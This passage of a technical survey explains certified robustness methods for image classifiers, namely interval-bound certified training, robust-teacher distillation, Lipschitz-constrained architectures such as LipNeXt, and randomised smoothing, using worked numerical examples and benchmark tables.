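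Training on L_IBP moves w in this direction. At w = 1, the slope of L_IBP with respect to w is 1.24, over three times the slope of the true worst loss, 0.38. The overestimate therefore adds pressure to flatten the function, beyond what robustness alone requires.

Flattening the function can make the network misclassify inputs it used to get right. Suppose that an input at x = 2 belongs to the rival class. With w = 1, the margin there is −0.5 and the network correctly predicts the rival. With w = 0.7, the margin is 0.1, so the prediction is wrong. Reducing w made the proof possible at x = 0, but it also moved the decision boundary from |x| = 1.5 to about 2.14. The lower clean accuracy of certifiably trained networks is the same kind of loss, although a real network has far more freedom than this one-parameter family.

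Starting this training at the full radius tends to fail. IBP multiplies the half-width of its intervals by the absolute values of the weights at each layer, so a neuron with 100 inputs and weights of size 0.1 widens them tenfold, and a few layers of such neurons can widen them a thousandfold. The usual remedy, which Gowal and colleagues introduced with the method, is to begin at ε = 0 and raise it gradually. They also mixed in the ordinary loss,

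κ·L_clean + (1 − κ)·L_IBP,

and lowered κ from 1 to 0 over the same period. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, recount that the gradual increase at first took hundreds of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Shi and colleagues shortened it in 2021 with starting weights chosen to keep the intervals from growing, an added penalty and normalisation between layers. De Palma now uses one epoch of ordinary training, 80 epochs of rising ε and 79 at the full radius for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

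CROWN-IBP computes intervals for the hidden layers with IBP, then uses CROWN's linear bounds to get a tighter bound on the output. On the small network with w = 1, this gives the true minimum of 0.5, so the loss is 0.47 and the exaggerated pressure on w disappears. The original recipe nevertheless used a weight β to shift gradually from the CROWN-IBP bound to the plain IBP bound as ε rose.

### Combining attacks with bounds

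The most successful recent losses lie between the underestimate and the overestimate. SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, applies IBP to a small box instead of the whole permitted region. An attack first finds a damaging input. SABR then places a box of half-width τε as close to that input as it can while keeping the box inside the region, and computes

L_SABR = L(IBP bounds over the small box).

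This is the IBP loss when τ = 1 and the adversarial loss when τ = 0. On the small network with w = 1 and ε = 1, the attack finds x = 1. For τ = 0.2 the box is [0.6, 1], where ReLU(−x) is always 0, so IBP gives the exact minimum of 0.5. The bound stays exact up to τ = 0.5. For larger τ, the box includes negative inputs and the bound falls to 0.3 at τ = 0.6 and −0.5 at τ = 1. Shrinking the box leaves fewer neurons unstable, which removes much of IBP's error.

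MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues (2024), is simpler still. It takes a weighted sum of the two losses:

L_MTL = α·L_IBP + (1 − α)·L_adv.

A similar method, CC-IBP, mixes the logit differences with the same weights and computes one loss from the mixture. De Palma and colleagues call all these losses "expressive", meaning that a single parameter moves them continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss.

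The best α can be very small. For CIFAR-10, De Palma uses α = 0.5 at 8/255 but only 0.004 at 2/255, where the MTL-IBP networks still reach 63.2% certified accuracy on average. One likely reason such a small α is enough is that the IBP loss can be very large. If the IBP bound on a margin is −500, the loss is about 500, and 0.4% of that is 2. By comparison, a correctly classified input with one rival class has a loss below 0.7.

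None of these mixtures is a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the small box leaves out most of the region and the weighted sum can fall below the true maximum. This doesn't affect the certificates, which use new bounds computed after training.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

For years, experiments showed that networks trained with loose IBP bounds had higher certified accuracy than networks trained with tighter linear relaxations, although one would expect a tighter bound to be a better training signal. Jovanović and colleagues named this the paradox of certified training. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), they traced it to optimisation, because tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

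A single neuron can produce such a jump. Take ReLU(x + b) with x in [−1, 1], so that the input to the ReLU lies between L = b − 1 and U = b + 1. CROWN usually bounds an unstable ReLU from below with a line of slope 1 if U is larger than −L and slope 0 otherwise. With b = −0.01 the slope is 0 and the lower bound on the output is 0. With b = 0.01 the slope is 1 and the lower bound is −0.99. The true minimum is 0 in both cases, and so is the IBP bound. Gradient descent relies on small steps changing the loss by small amounts, but here a change of 0.02 in the bias shifts the bound by almost 1.

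IBP's bounds also become tighter during training. In the example with adjustable w, the gap between the true minimum and the IBP bound equals w, so lowering w both makes the network more robust and tightens the bound. Melis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mao and colleagues, which found that training real networks with IBP tightens IBP's bounds, while training without it does not.

The paradox looks weaker in the newest results. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned CROWN-IBP and plain IBP for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.3% clean and 60.9% certified accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 56.0% for IBP. The best CROWN-IBP settings kept substantial weight on its tighter bound until the end of training. At 8/255, that weight had to fall almost to zero, as in the original recipe. So tighter bounds can help at a small radius if the training is tuned for them, and much of their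 poor record reflects how hard they are to optimise.

### What interval bounds can and cannot represent

Even a perfect optimiser would face limits, because some networks compute a robust function in a form that IBP cannot verify. For a network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLUs, the limit follows from a short argument. Its output is a constant plus a sum of terms vᵢ·ReLU(aᵢx + bᵢ), and over [−1, 1] each term only rises or only falls. Each term therefore has its lowest and highest values at the two ends of the interval. IBP adds the lowest values to get its lower bound and the highest to get its upper bound, so:

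- the two IBP bounds add up to y(−1) + y(1);
- the distance between them is at least the total distance that y travels up and down across the interval, since movements of different terms can cancel but cannot reinforce each other beyond their sum.

For y = 1.5 − |x| on [−1, 1], both end values are 0.5, and y rises by 1 and then falls by 1. The IBP bounds add up to 1 and lie at least 2 apart, so the lower bound is at most −0.5. IBP therefore cannot prove that this function is positive on the interval if the network has one hidden layer, whatever its weights or number of neurons. A proof with one hidden layer requires changing the function.

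A second hidden layer removes the obstacle. The network

y = 0.5 + ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1)

also equals 1.5 − |x| for every x. On [−1, 1] the last two terms are 0, and IBP detects this because their inputs are never positive. The expression inside the large ReLU has interval bounds of −1 and 1, and the ReLU raises the lower one to 0. IBP therefore gives y ≥ 0.5, which is exact. Whether IBP can verify a function thus depends on how the network computes it, and training has to find a suitable form among many unsuitable ones.

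De Palma notes that, according to recent theoretical work, networks trained with tighter relaxations have greater representational power. IBP is easier to optimise but restricts what the network can express, so researchers have also tried to make tight relaxations trainable, for example by smoothing the loss.

### What careful tuning changes

Researchers reported that each new training method beat its predecessors, but they had often tuned their own method more carefully than the others. In 2025 Mao, Balauca and Vechev released CTBench, a library that implements the main methods in one framework and searches systematically for good settings. Most certified accuracies rose under CTBench. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two older methods gained more than the newer ones. IBP rose from 52.9% to 56.0% and CROWN-IBP from 54.0% to 57.1%, while SABR rose from 62.8% to 63.6% and MTL-IBP from 63.2% to 64.4%.

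CTBench still reported one network per method. Nearly every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so Kaulen and colleagues object that a single network shows only the trade-off its trainers chose. They instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which no other network they found is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For each method and data set, they trained 300 networks, using an optimiser that picks the next settings based on the results so far. They ranked the candidates with fast incomplete verification, then computed the final figures with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image.

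The table compares CTBench's CIFAR-10 networks with those that Kaulen and colleagues selected from their fronts as the closest counterparts. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Training method | CTBench, 2/255 | Kaulen and colleagues, 2/255 | CTBench, 8/255 | Kaulen and colleagues, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 69.2% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 51.0% / 35.4% |
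| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% / 57.1% | 76.3% / 60.9% | 48.3% / 32.6% | 52.5% / 34.4% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 80.2% / 64.4% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 56.1% / 34.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 54.2% / 35.3% |

At 2/255 the newer methods are clearly better, with SABR strongest where clean accuracy matters most and MTL-IBP slightly ahead on certified accuracy. At 8/255 there is little to choose between them. All four methods contribute networks to the combined front, and certified accuracy hardly exceeds 35% whichever one is used. Years of new losses have brought almost no progress at this radius with ordinary ReLU networks. (Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit do better there.)

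Several of the gains came from settings that later studies had held constant or dropped. For example, keeping some weight on the clean loss mattered a good deal for IBP and CROWN-IBP. Training at a larger radius than the one used for testing was also an effective way to adjust the balance between clean and certified accuracy.

All these figures are probably higher than they would be on new images. Researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their numbers comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images for selection, the fronts were worse at 2/255 for every method and almost always worse at 8/255. Training on fewer images may account for part of that drop. Choosing settings on the test set affects only the estimate of how many new images will receive a certificate.

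### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certifiably trained ones but almost impossible to certify. Two studies from 2026 try to transfer some of this accuracy to certifiably trained networks through distillation, in which a "student" network learns both to fit the labels and to imitate a "teacher" network. In both studies, the teacher is adversarially trained and the student has the same architecture.

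De Palma makes the student imitate the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. If h denotes the student's features and hₜ the teacher's, the worst mismatch within the radius is

max ‖h(x′) − hₜ(x)‖², over all x′ within ε of x.

This maximum also takes too much computation to find exactly, so De Palma bounds it in the same two ways as the classification loss, from below with an attack and from above with IBP. The method, CC-Dist, combines the two bounds using the same weight α as CC-IBP and adds the result to the CC-IBP loss.

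Melis and colleagues imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, keeps the IBP half of MTL-IBP but replaces the adversarial half:

L = α·L_IBP + (1 − α)·KL(teacher at x ‖ student at the attacked input).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The change gives the student a finite target margin. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes, the ideal margin is log 9, about 2.2, whereas in ordinary adversarial training a larger margin always lowers the loss a little. Melis and colleagues suggest that the resulting loss is smoother and so combines better with IBP.

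The next table compares the results with those of CC-IBP, which is CC-Dist without a teacher, and those of the well-tuned networks from the Pareto study. Each cell again gives clean and certified accuracy. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Method | Teacher | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP (De Palma) | No | 79.8% / 63.5% | 54.1% / 34.9% | 41.3% / 26.5% |
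| CC-Dist (De Palma) | Yes | 81.6% / 64.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% | 43.9% / 27.6% |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | Yes | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| SABR (Kaulen and colleagues) | No | 82.0% / 64.1% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
| MTL-IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | No | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

The comparison between CC-IBP and CC-Dist is the most reliable in the table, because De Palma trained six networks of each kind with the same code. The teacher in CC-Dist raises clean accuracy in every column and certified accuracy at the two smaller radii. At 8/255, the difference in certified accuracy is within the variation between runs. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes, the teacher raises clean accuracy from 26.4% to 28.6% and certified accuracy from 13.6% to 14.1%.

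The student has far more provable robustness than its teacher. In the CIFAR-10 experiment at 2/255, the teacher had 1.2% certified accuracy on the first 500 images, and the student had 64.4%. The student's clean accuracy was about seven points lower than the teacher's, and its accuracy under attack was less than three points lower. At 8/255, clean accuracy fell much further, from 78.2% to 55.1%, although accuracy under attack fell only from 41.6% to 36.8%.

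It is less clear whether distillation is the best way to achieve these gains. Careful tuning without a teacher gives about the same result on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and higher certified accuracy than either distillation method on TinyImageNet. Differences of a percentage point or less mean little, because the studies used different verifiers or time limits, and Kaulen and colleagues report the best of many networks while De Palma reports averages. None of these studies combined a teacher with tuning as extensive as that of Kaulen and colleagues.

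The two distillation papers also report different results for CC-Dist. Melis and colleagues retrained it with their own code and teacher and obtained 59.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 65.2% for AD-CERT in the same set-up. De Palma's average for CC-Dist was 64.4%. Melis and colleagues used the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT and acknowledge that further tuning could narrow the gap. Most of the 5.4-point advantage may reflect those settings and the choice of teacher. Comparing AD-CERT's 65.2% with De Palma's 64.4% gives a fairer estimate of less than one point.

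### When timeouts hide which network is more robust

Certified training leaves far fewer images undecided than ordinary training, but it still leaves some. For a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The first three columns of figures below are from Ladner and colleagues. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy.

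| Data set and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
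| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

A misclassified image is its own counterexample, so it should not cause a timeout. A timeout means that the network classified the image correctly but the verifier found neither a proof of robustness nor an adversarial example. The certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the share of images that the network classifies correctly and robustly, and the figure in the last column is an upper bound.

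For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the true share therefore lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for CNN-7 and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide version. The ranges overlap, so either network could be the more robust one. If the same fraction p of each network's timeouts is robust, the wide network is ahead when

60.28 + 14.33p > 66.04 + 6.58p,

that is, when p exceeds about 74%. But p need not be the same for both networks, and the table gives no way to estimate it. The ranges overlap in the other two pairs as well, so the figures do not settle which network is more robust in any of the three.

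Kaulen and colleagues warn that a short time limit may favour smaller networks in such comparisons, because wider ones tend to take longer to verify. Longer limits can require much more computation, though. Verifying the MTL-IBP networks on their CIFAR-10 front at 2/255 took 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds and 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and the front stayed the same. Kaulen and colleagues would rather see researchers train networks that are quick to verify than run verifiers for longer to gain a few more certificates.

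For someone who needs certificates, proofs that a verifier can finish matter more than robustness that nobody can confirm. With 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier certifies 576 more of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 for the narrower network than for the wide one. The wide network correctly classifies 183 more of the unaltered images.

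## Limiting by design how fast the output can change

The certifiably trained networks in the previous section still need a verifier, which may run for minutes on a single image. Another approach is to build the network so that its logits can never change faster than a known rate. Computing a certificate then takes one run of the network and one division.

### From a rate limit to a radius

Let F(x) be the list of logits for input x. The network is L-Lipschitz under ℓ2 distance if

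‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The smallest L that satisfies this is the network's Lipschitz constant. Any larger number is also a valid bound, though a cruder one.

Suppose that an attacker changes x by δ. The logits then move by some vector v of length at most L·‖δ‖. The gap between the predicted class a and a rival b shrinks by v_b − v_a, which is at most √2·‖v‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the worst case, the top logit falls and the rival's rises by the same amount. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as √2·L·‖δ‖ is smaller than the margin, which gives the radius

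R = margin / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 0.8 and L = 1, R is about 0.57. Hein and Andriushchenko's formula also divides a score gap by a slope, but it needs a new slope bound for the ball around each input, whereas here the same L holds for all inputs.

Needing little computation matters most when a network makes many predictions at once. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) certified networks that label every pixel of an image. Each pixel has its own radius, but an attack limited to size ε has to divide that size among the pixels whose labels it changes. Pixels with radii r₁, r₂, … can all change label only if r₁² + r₂² + … ≤ ε². If ε = 0.1 and three pixels have radii of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.09, an attacker might change any one of them but not all three. On street scenes of 1024 × 1024 pixels, the method guaranteed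 81.8% pixel accuracy at ε = 0.1, in about 0.1 seconds per image.

### Why an ordinary network gets a useless radius

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an easy upper bound. The constant of a weighted sum is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The constant of a ReLU is 1. If each of ten layers can double the length of a change, the product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the radius for a margin of 0.8 is about 0.0006, compared with 0.57 when the constant is 1.

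The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often far higher than the network's true constant, because a layer may shrink the changes that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4.

A better estimate of L would not give most ordinary networks useful certificates. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero at a distance of about 0.07, so no sound method could certify a larger radius for that image. The fall also implies that this network's L is at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or about 100. For the same image, a network built to have L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, read from the plot.

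### Layers that preserve length

The product bound is exact if every layer preserves the length of every change to its input. The square weight matrices that do this are the orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I and only rotate or reflect their input. An ordinary training step would destroy orthogonality, so designers need a way to maintain it.

One way is to let training adjust an unrestricted matrix θ and to compute W from it. Let A = θ − θᵀ. Two common formulas are

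The Cayley transform is W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, and the matrix exponential is W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + ….

The Cayley transform and the matrix exponential both give an orthogonal W for every θ. For example, if A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), its Cayley transform has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53°. The exponential of the same A is a rotation by 0.5 radians, or about 29°.

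Near-orthogonal layers need less computation than orthogonal ones, but guarantee only that a change in the input does not grow. The AOL layer divides each column of its parameter matrix θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of θᵀθ. For a matrix with columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the divisors are √2 and √3, and the resulting matrix multiplies lengths by between 0.41 and 1. In practice, such layers become close to orthogonal during training. Adding a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss takes even less computation, but does not strictly limit how much a change can grow.

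The choice of activation also affects the certified radius. A ReLU never lengthens a change, but it erases negative values, and a network may need extra weights to make up for this. The small network from the section on verification, y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), is an example. Its first layer maps x to (x, −x), which multiplies lengths by √2, and its output layer also has a constant of √2. The product is 2, although the true constant of y = 1.5 − |x| is 1. Since y is already a margin, the radius formula's factor of √2 does not apply, and the certified radius at x = 0 is 1.5/2 = 0.75, half the true distance to the boundary. With a single absolute value in place of the two ReLUs, the product is 1 and the certificate is exact.

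Lipschitz networks therefore tend to use the absolute value or MinMax, which sorts values in pairs, turning (−1, 3) into (3, −1). Brau and colleagues report that ReLU can also suffice in theory if the layers have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

### Why attention resists the limit

Standard attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It replaces each token's values with a weighted average over all tokens, and the weights depend on products of the tokens themselves. Take two tokens with the single values x and t, and set all the learned weights to 1. The first token's new value is

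p·x + (1 − p)·t, where p = exp(x²)/(exp(x²) + exp(xt)).

At x = 0, its slope with respect to x is 1/2 + t²/4, which is 25.5 for t = 10 and 2,500.5 for t = 100. The slope grows without limit as t increases, so no single L bounds it for every t.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) replaces the product with a squared distance and proves a finite bound, provided the same weights process both tokens being compared. According to Brau and colleagues, this bound gets worse as the input gets longer.

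In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified attention and kept every weight matrix within a limit throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter language model with a bound below 10 predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. A version that matched the ordinary model needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴. Its internal values never exceeded 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, so it runs far from the worst case that a certificate has to cover. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

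### LipNeXt

The largest Lipschitz image classifiers so far use neither attention nor convolutions. A convolution applies one small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the whole image. In *LipNeXt* (January 2026), Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained these classifiers with one and two billion parameters.

Each block of the network consists of steps that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. The block first adds a learned value for every position in the image. It then multiplies the features at each position by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some of the resulting channels by one position, and multiplies by Rᵀ. In the standard CIFAR-10 model, a sixteenth of the channels shift in each of the four directions, wrapping round at the edges. Finally, the block multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix, adds a bias and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

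The shifts are how information travels between neighbouring positions. Without them, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. Hu and colleagues chose shifts because a convolution on one channel preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, and such a convolution is a shift. For a small kernel, the reason is short. Copies of the kernel at different positions must be perpendicular to each other. If the first and last non-zero entries are a and b, one can slide a copy until only those two overlap, and the product ab would then have to be zero. (The theorem in the paper omits the condition on size, but needs it: on a row of three pixels that wraps round, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves lengths. The network's guarantee doesn't depend on this, since a shift preserves lengths anyway.)

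LipNeXt's optimiser updates its orthogonal matrices directly. Each step replaces W with W·exp(A), where A is a small matrix derived from the gradient with Aᵀ = −A. This makes exp(A) orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so W stays orthogonal. Because the steps are small, the first few terms of the exponential's series are enough. For a rotation by 0.01 radians, I + A + A²/2 changes lengths by about one part in a billion. These errors still add up, so the optimiser resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one once per epoch. Hu and colleagues train in a 16-bit number format with much larger rounding errors, and Brau and colleagues caution that the limit on how fast the output can change then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

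The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for LipNeXt and three earlier Lipschitz models. All the radii are ℓ2 distances, so these results are not comparable with the ℓ∞ results in the previous section.

| Model | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
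| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

A radius of 36/255 is about 0.14, enough to change one colour value of one pixel by 14% of its range. Hu and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results for radii up to 108/255, about 0.42, but not for radius 1. LipNeXt's lead over a BRONet of similar size is small at 36/255 and larger at 108/255. Making LipNeXt four times larger without adding data improves its result at 36/255 but worsens it at 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Adding images from a generative model helps every design. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified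 accuracy.

For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate models for the two radii. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Model | Parameters | Generated training images | Model for radius 36/255 | Model for radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
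| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The eight-point gain at radius 1 is less impressive than it looks, because the only earlier model in the comparison is about 40 times smaller. At 36/255, BRONet with generated images comes within half a point of LipNeXt's certified accuracy with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Size does help LipNeXt. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels at a fixed depth raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

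Limiting how fast the output can change still lowers clean accuracy considerably on ImageNet. A standard ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, labels roughly 76% of the images correctly, compared with 57.0% and 41.0% for the two largest LipNeXt models.

### How the training loss sets the price

Dividing all of a network's logits by L makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction, so limiting L does not by itself rule out any classification. The division doesn't change the certified radius either, since a margin of 8 with L = 10 gives the same 0.57 as a margin of 0.8 with L = 1. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) concludes that 1-Lipschitz networks can classify as well as unconstrained ones, and that the parameters of the loss determine the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

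One such parameter is the temperature, which divides the logits in the training loss. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, point out that lowering the temperature has the same effect as raising L, so training with L = 4 is equivalent to training with L = 1 and a temperature of 0.25. They trained the same Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with different values of L. The last column uses the AutoAttack collection at a radius of 0.5, over three times the certified radius.

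| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Accuracy under attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| Ordinary network | 93.0% | – | 0.3% |

The cross-entropy loss explains the pattern. With two classes, the size of the loss gradient with respect to an image's margin m is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(m)). At L = 1, this expression is 0.52 for a misclassified image with a margin of −0.1 and 0.38 for a correctly classified one with a margin of 0.5, so training pushes almost as strongly to widen a safe margin as to correct an error. If L = 32 scales the margins up to −3.2 and 16, the values are 0.96 and about 0.0000001, and nearly all the push is towards correcting the error. Training at L = 1 sacrifices accuracy on many difficult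 images for margins wider than 36/255 requires, which is probably why L = 4 is better in every column.

Subtracting a fixed offset from the correct class's logit in the training loss gives more direct control. An image then counts as well classified only if its margin exceeds the offset. A typical offset is √2·L·ε, the margin needed to certify radius ε, which is 0.2 for L = 1 and ε = 36/255. LipNeXt adapts the offset to the closest rival class and increases the training radius to 1.5 times the test radius.

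Chiron and colleagues also adjusted L automatically until the network's confidence matched its accuracy. Without an offset, L settled near 35, where clean accuracy was 86.6% and certified accuracy was 34.5%. With an offset of 3, clean accuracy fell to 76.9% and certified accuracy rose to 63.1%. Matching confidence to accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose L when certificates are the main goal.

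The formula can also miss much of a network's robustness. The network with L = 128 has almost no certificates at radius 0.14 but still labels about a third of the images correctly under attack at radius 0.5. Its logits probably change much more slowly near most images than the global limit allows. Massena and colleagues likewise found that the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack widened with the radius in their segmentation networks.

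## Certifying a classifier by adding random noise

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier architecture. It runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input and predicts the class that gets the most votes. The noise limits how fast each class's share of the votes can change as the input moves, even where the classifier's own output changes abruptly. The larger the winning class's majority, the further the input can move before the prediction could change.

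### The smoothed classifier

The base classifier f can be any function that assigns a class to each input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier g as

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest, where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each input value gets independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The output g(x) is the class that f gives most often to noisy copies of x.

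The two classifiers can disagree. Suppose x is a single number, σ = 1, and f predicts class B when x is between −0.61 and 0.61 and class A otherwise. At x = 0, f predicts B, but 54% of the noisy copies fall outside the interval, so g predicts A.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. For a colour image with 150,528 values and σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, whereas the certified radius rarely exceeds 2. Random noise is a weak test of a network's robustness, but smoothing can still provide a certificate because the certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the image, not to the network itself.

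### The certified radius

Suppose that f labels noisy copies of x as class A with probability at least p_A, and as any other single class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that g then predicts A at every point whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) ≈ 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2.

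With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28), or about 0.53. If p_B is unknown, we can replace it with 1 − p_A, which is always a valid upper bound. The formula then simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which gives 0.42 in this example.

The linear classifier from the first section provides a check on the formula. Its score at (1, 1) is 5. Its weight vector has length 5, so noise with σ = 0.5 changes the score by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation 2.5. The score is two standard deviations above zero, so p_A = 0.977 and R = 0.5 × 2 = 1, exactly the distance to the boundary. With σ = 1, the score is one standard deviation above zero, and R is again 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing never changes the predictions of a two-class linear classifier and that the formula always gives its exact radius.

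### Why no base classifier can do worse

If an attacker changes x by δ, the noisy copies centre on x + δ. The proof finds the smallest share of votes that A could receive there, among all base classifiers that give A a share of at least p_A at x.

The set of points that f labels A must capture a probability p_A when the noise centres on x. In the worst case, it captures as little as possible after the shift. At a point z, the ratio of the shifted noise density to the original one is

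exp((2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²)/(2σ²)).

The worst set consists of the points where this ratio is lowest. If a set included high-ratio points and left out low-ratio ones, replacing some of the high-ratio points with low-ratio points of equal original probability would reduce the set's probability after the shift. This is the reasoning behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

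The ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst set is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The shift moves the centre of the noise towards this boundary by ‖δ‖, which leaves class A with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The same argument in reverse shows that a rival's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A is certain to stay ahead as long as

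Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ,

which rearranges to ‖δ‖ < R.

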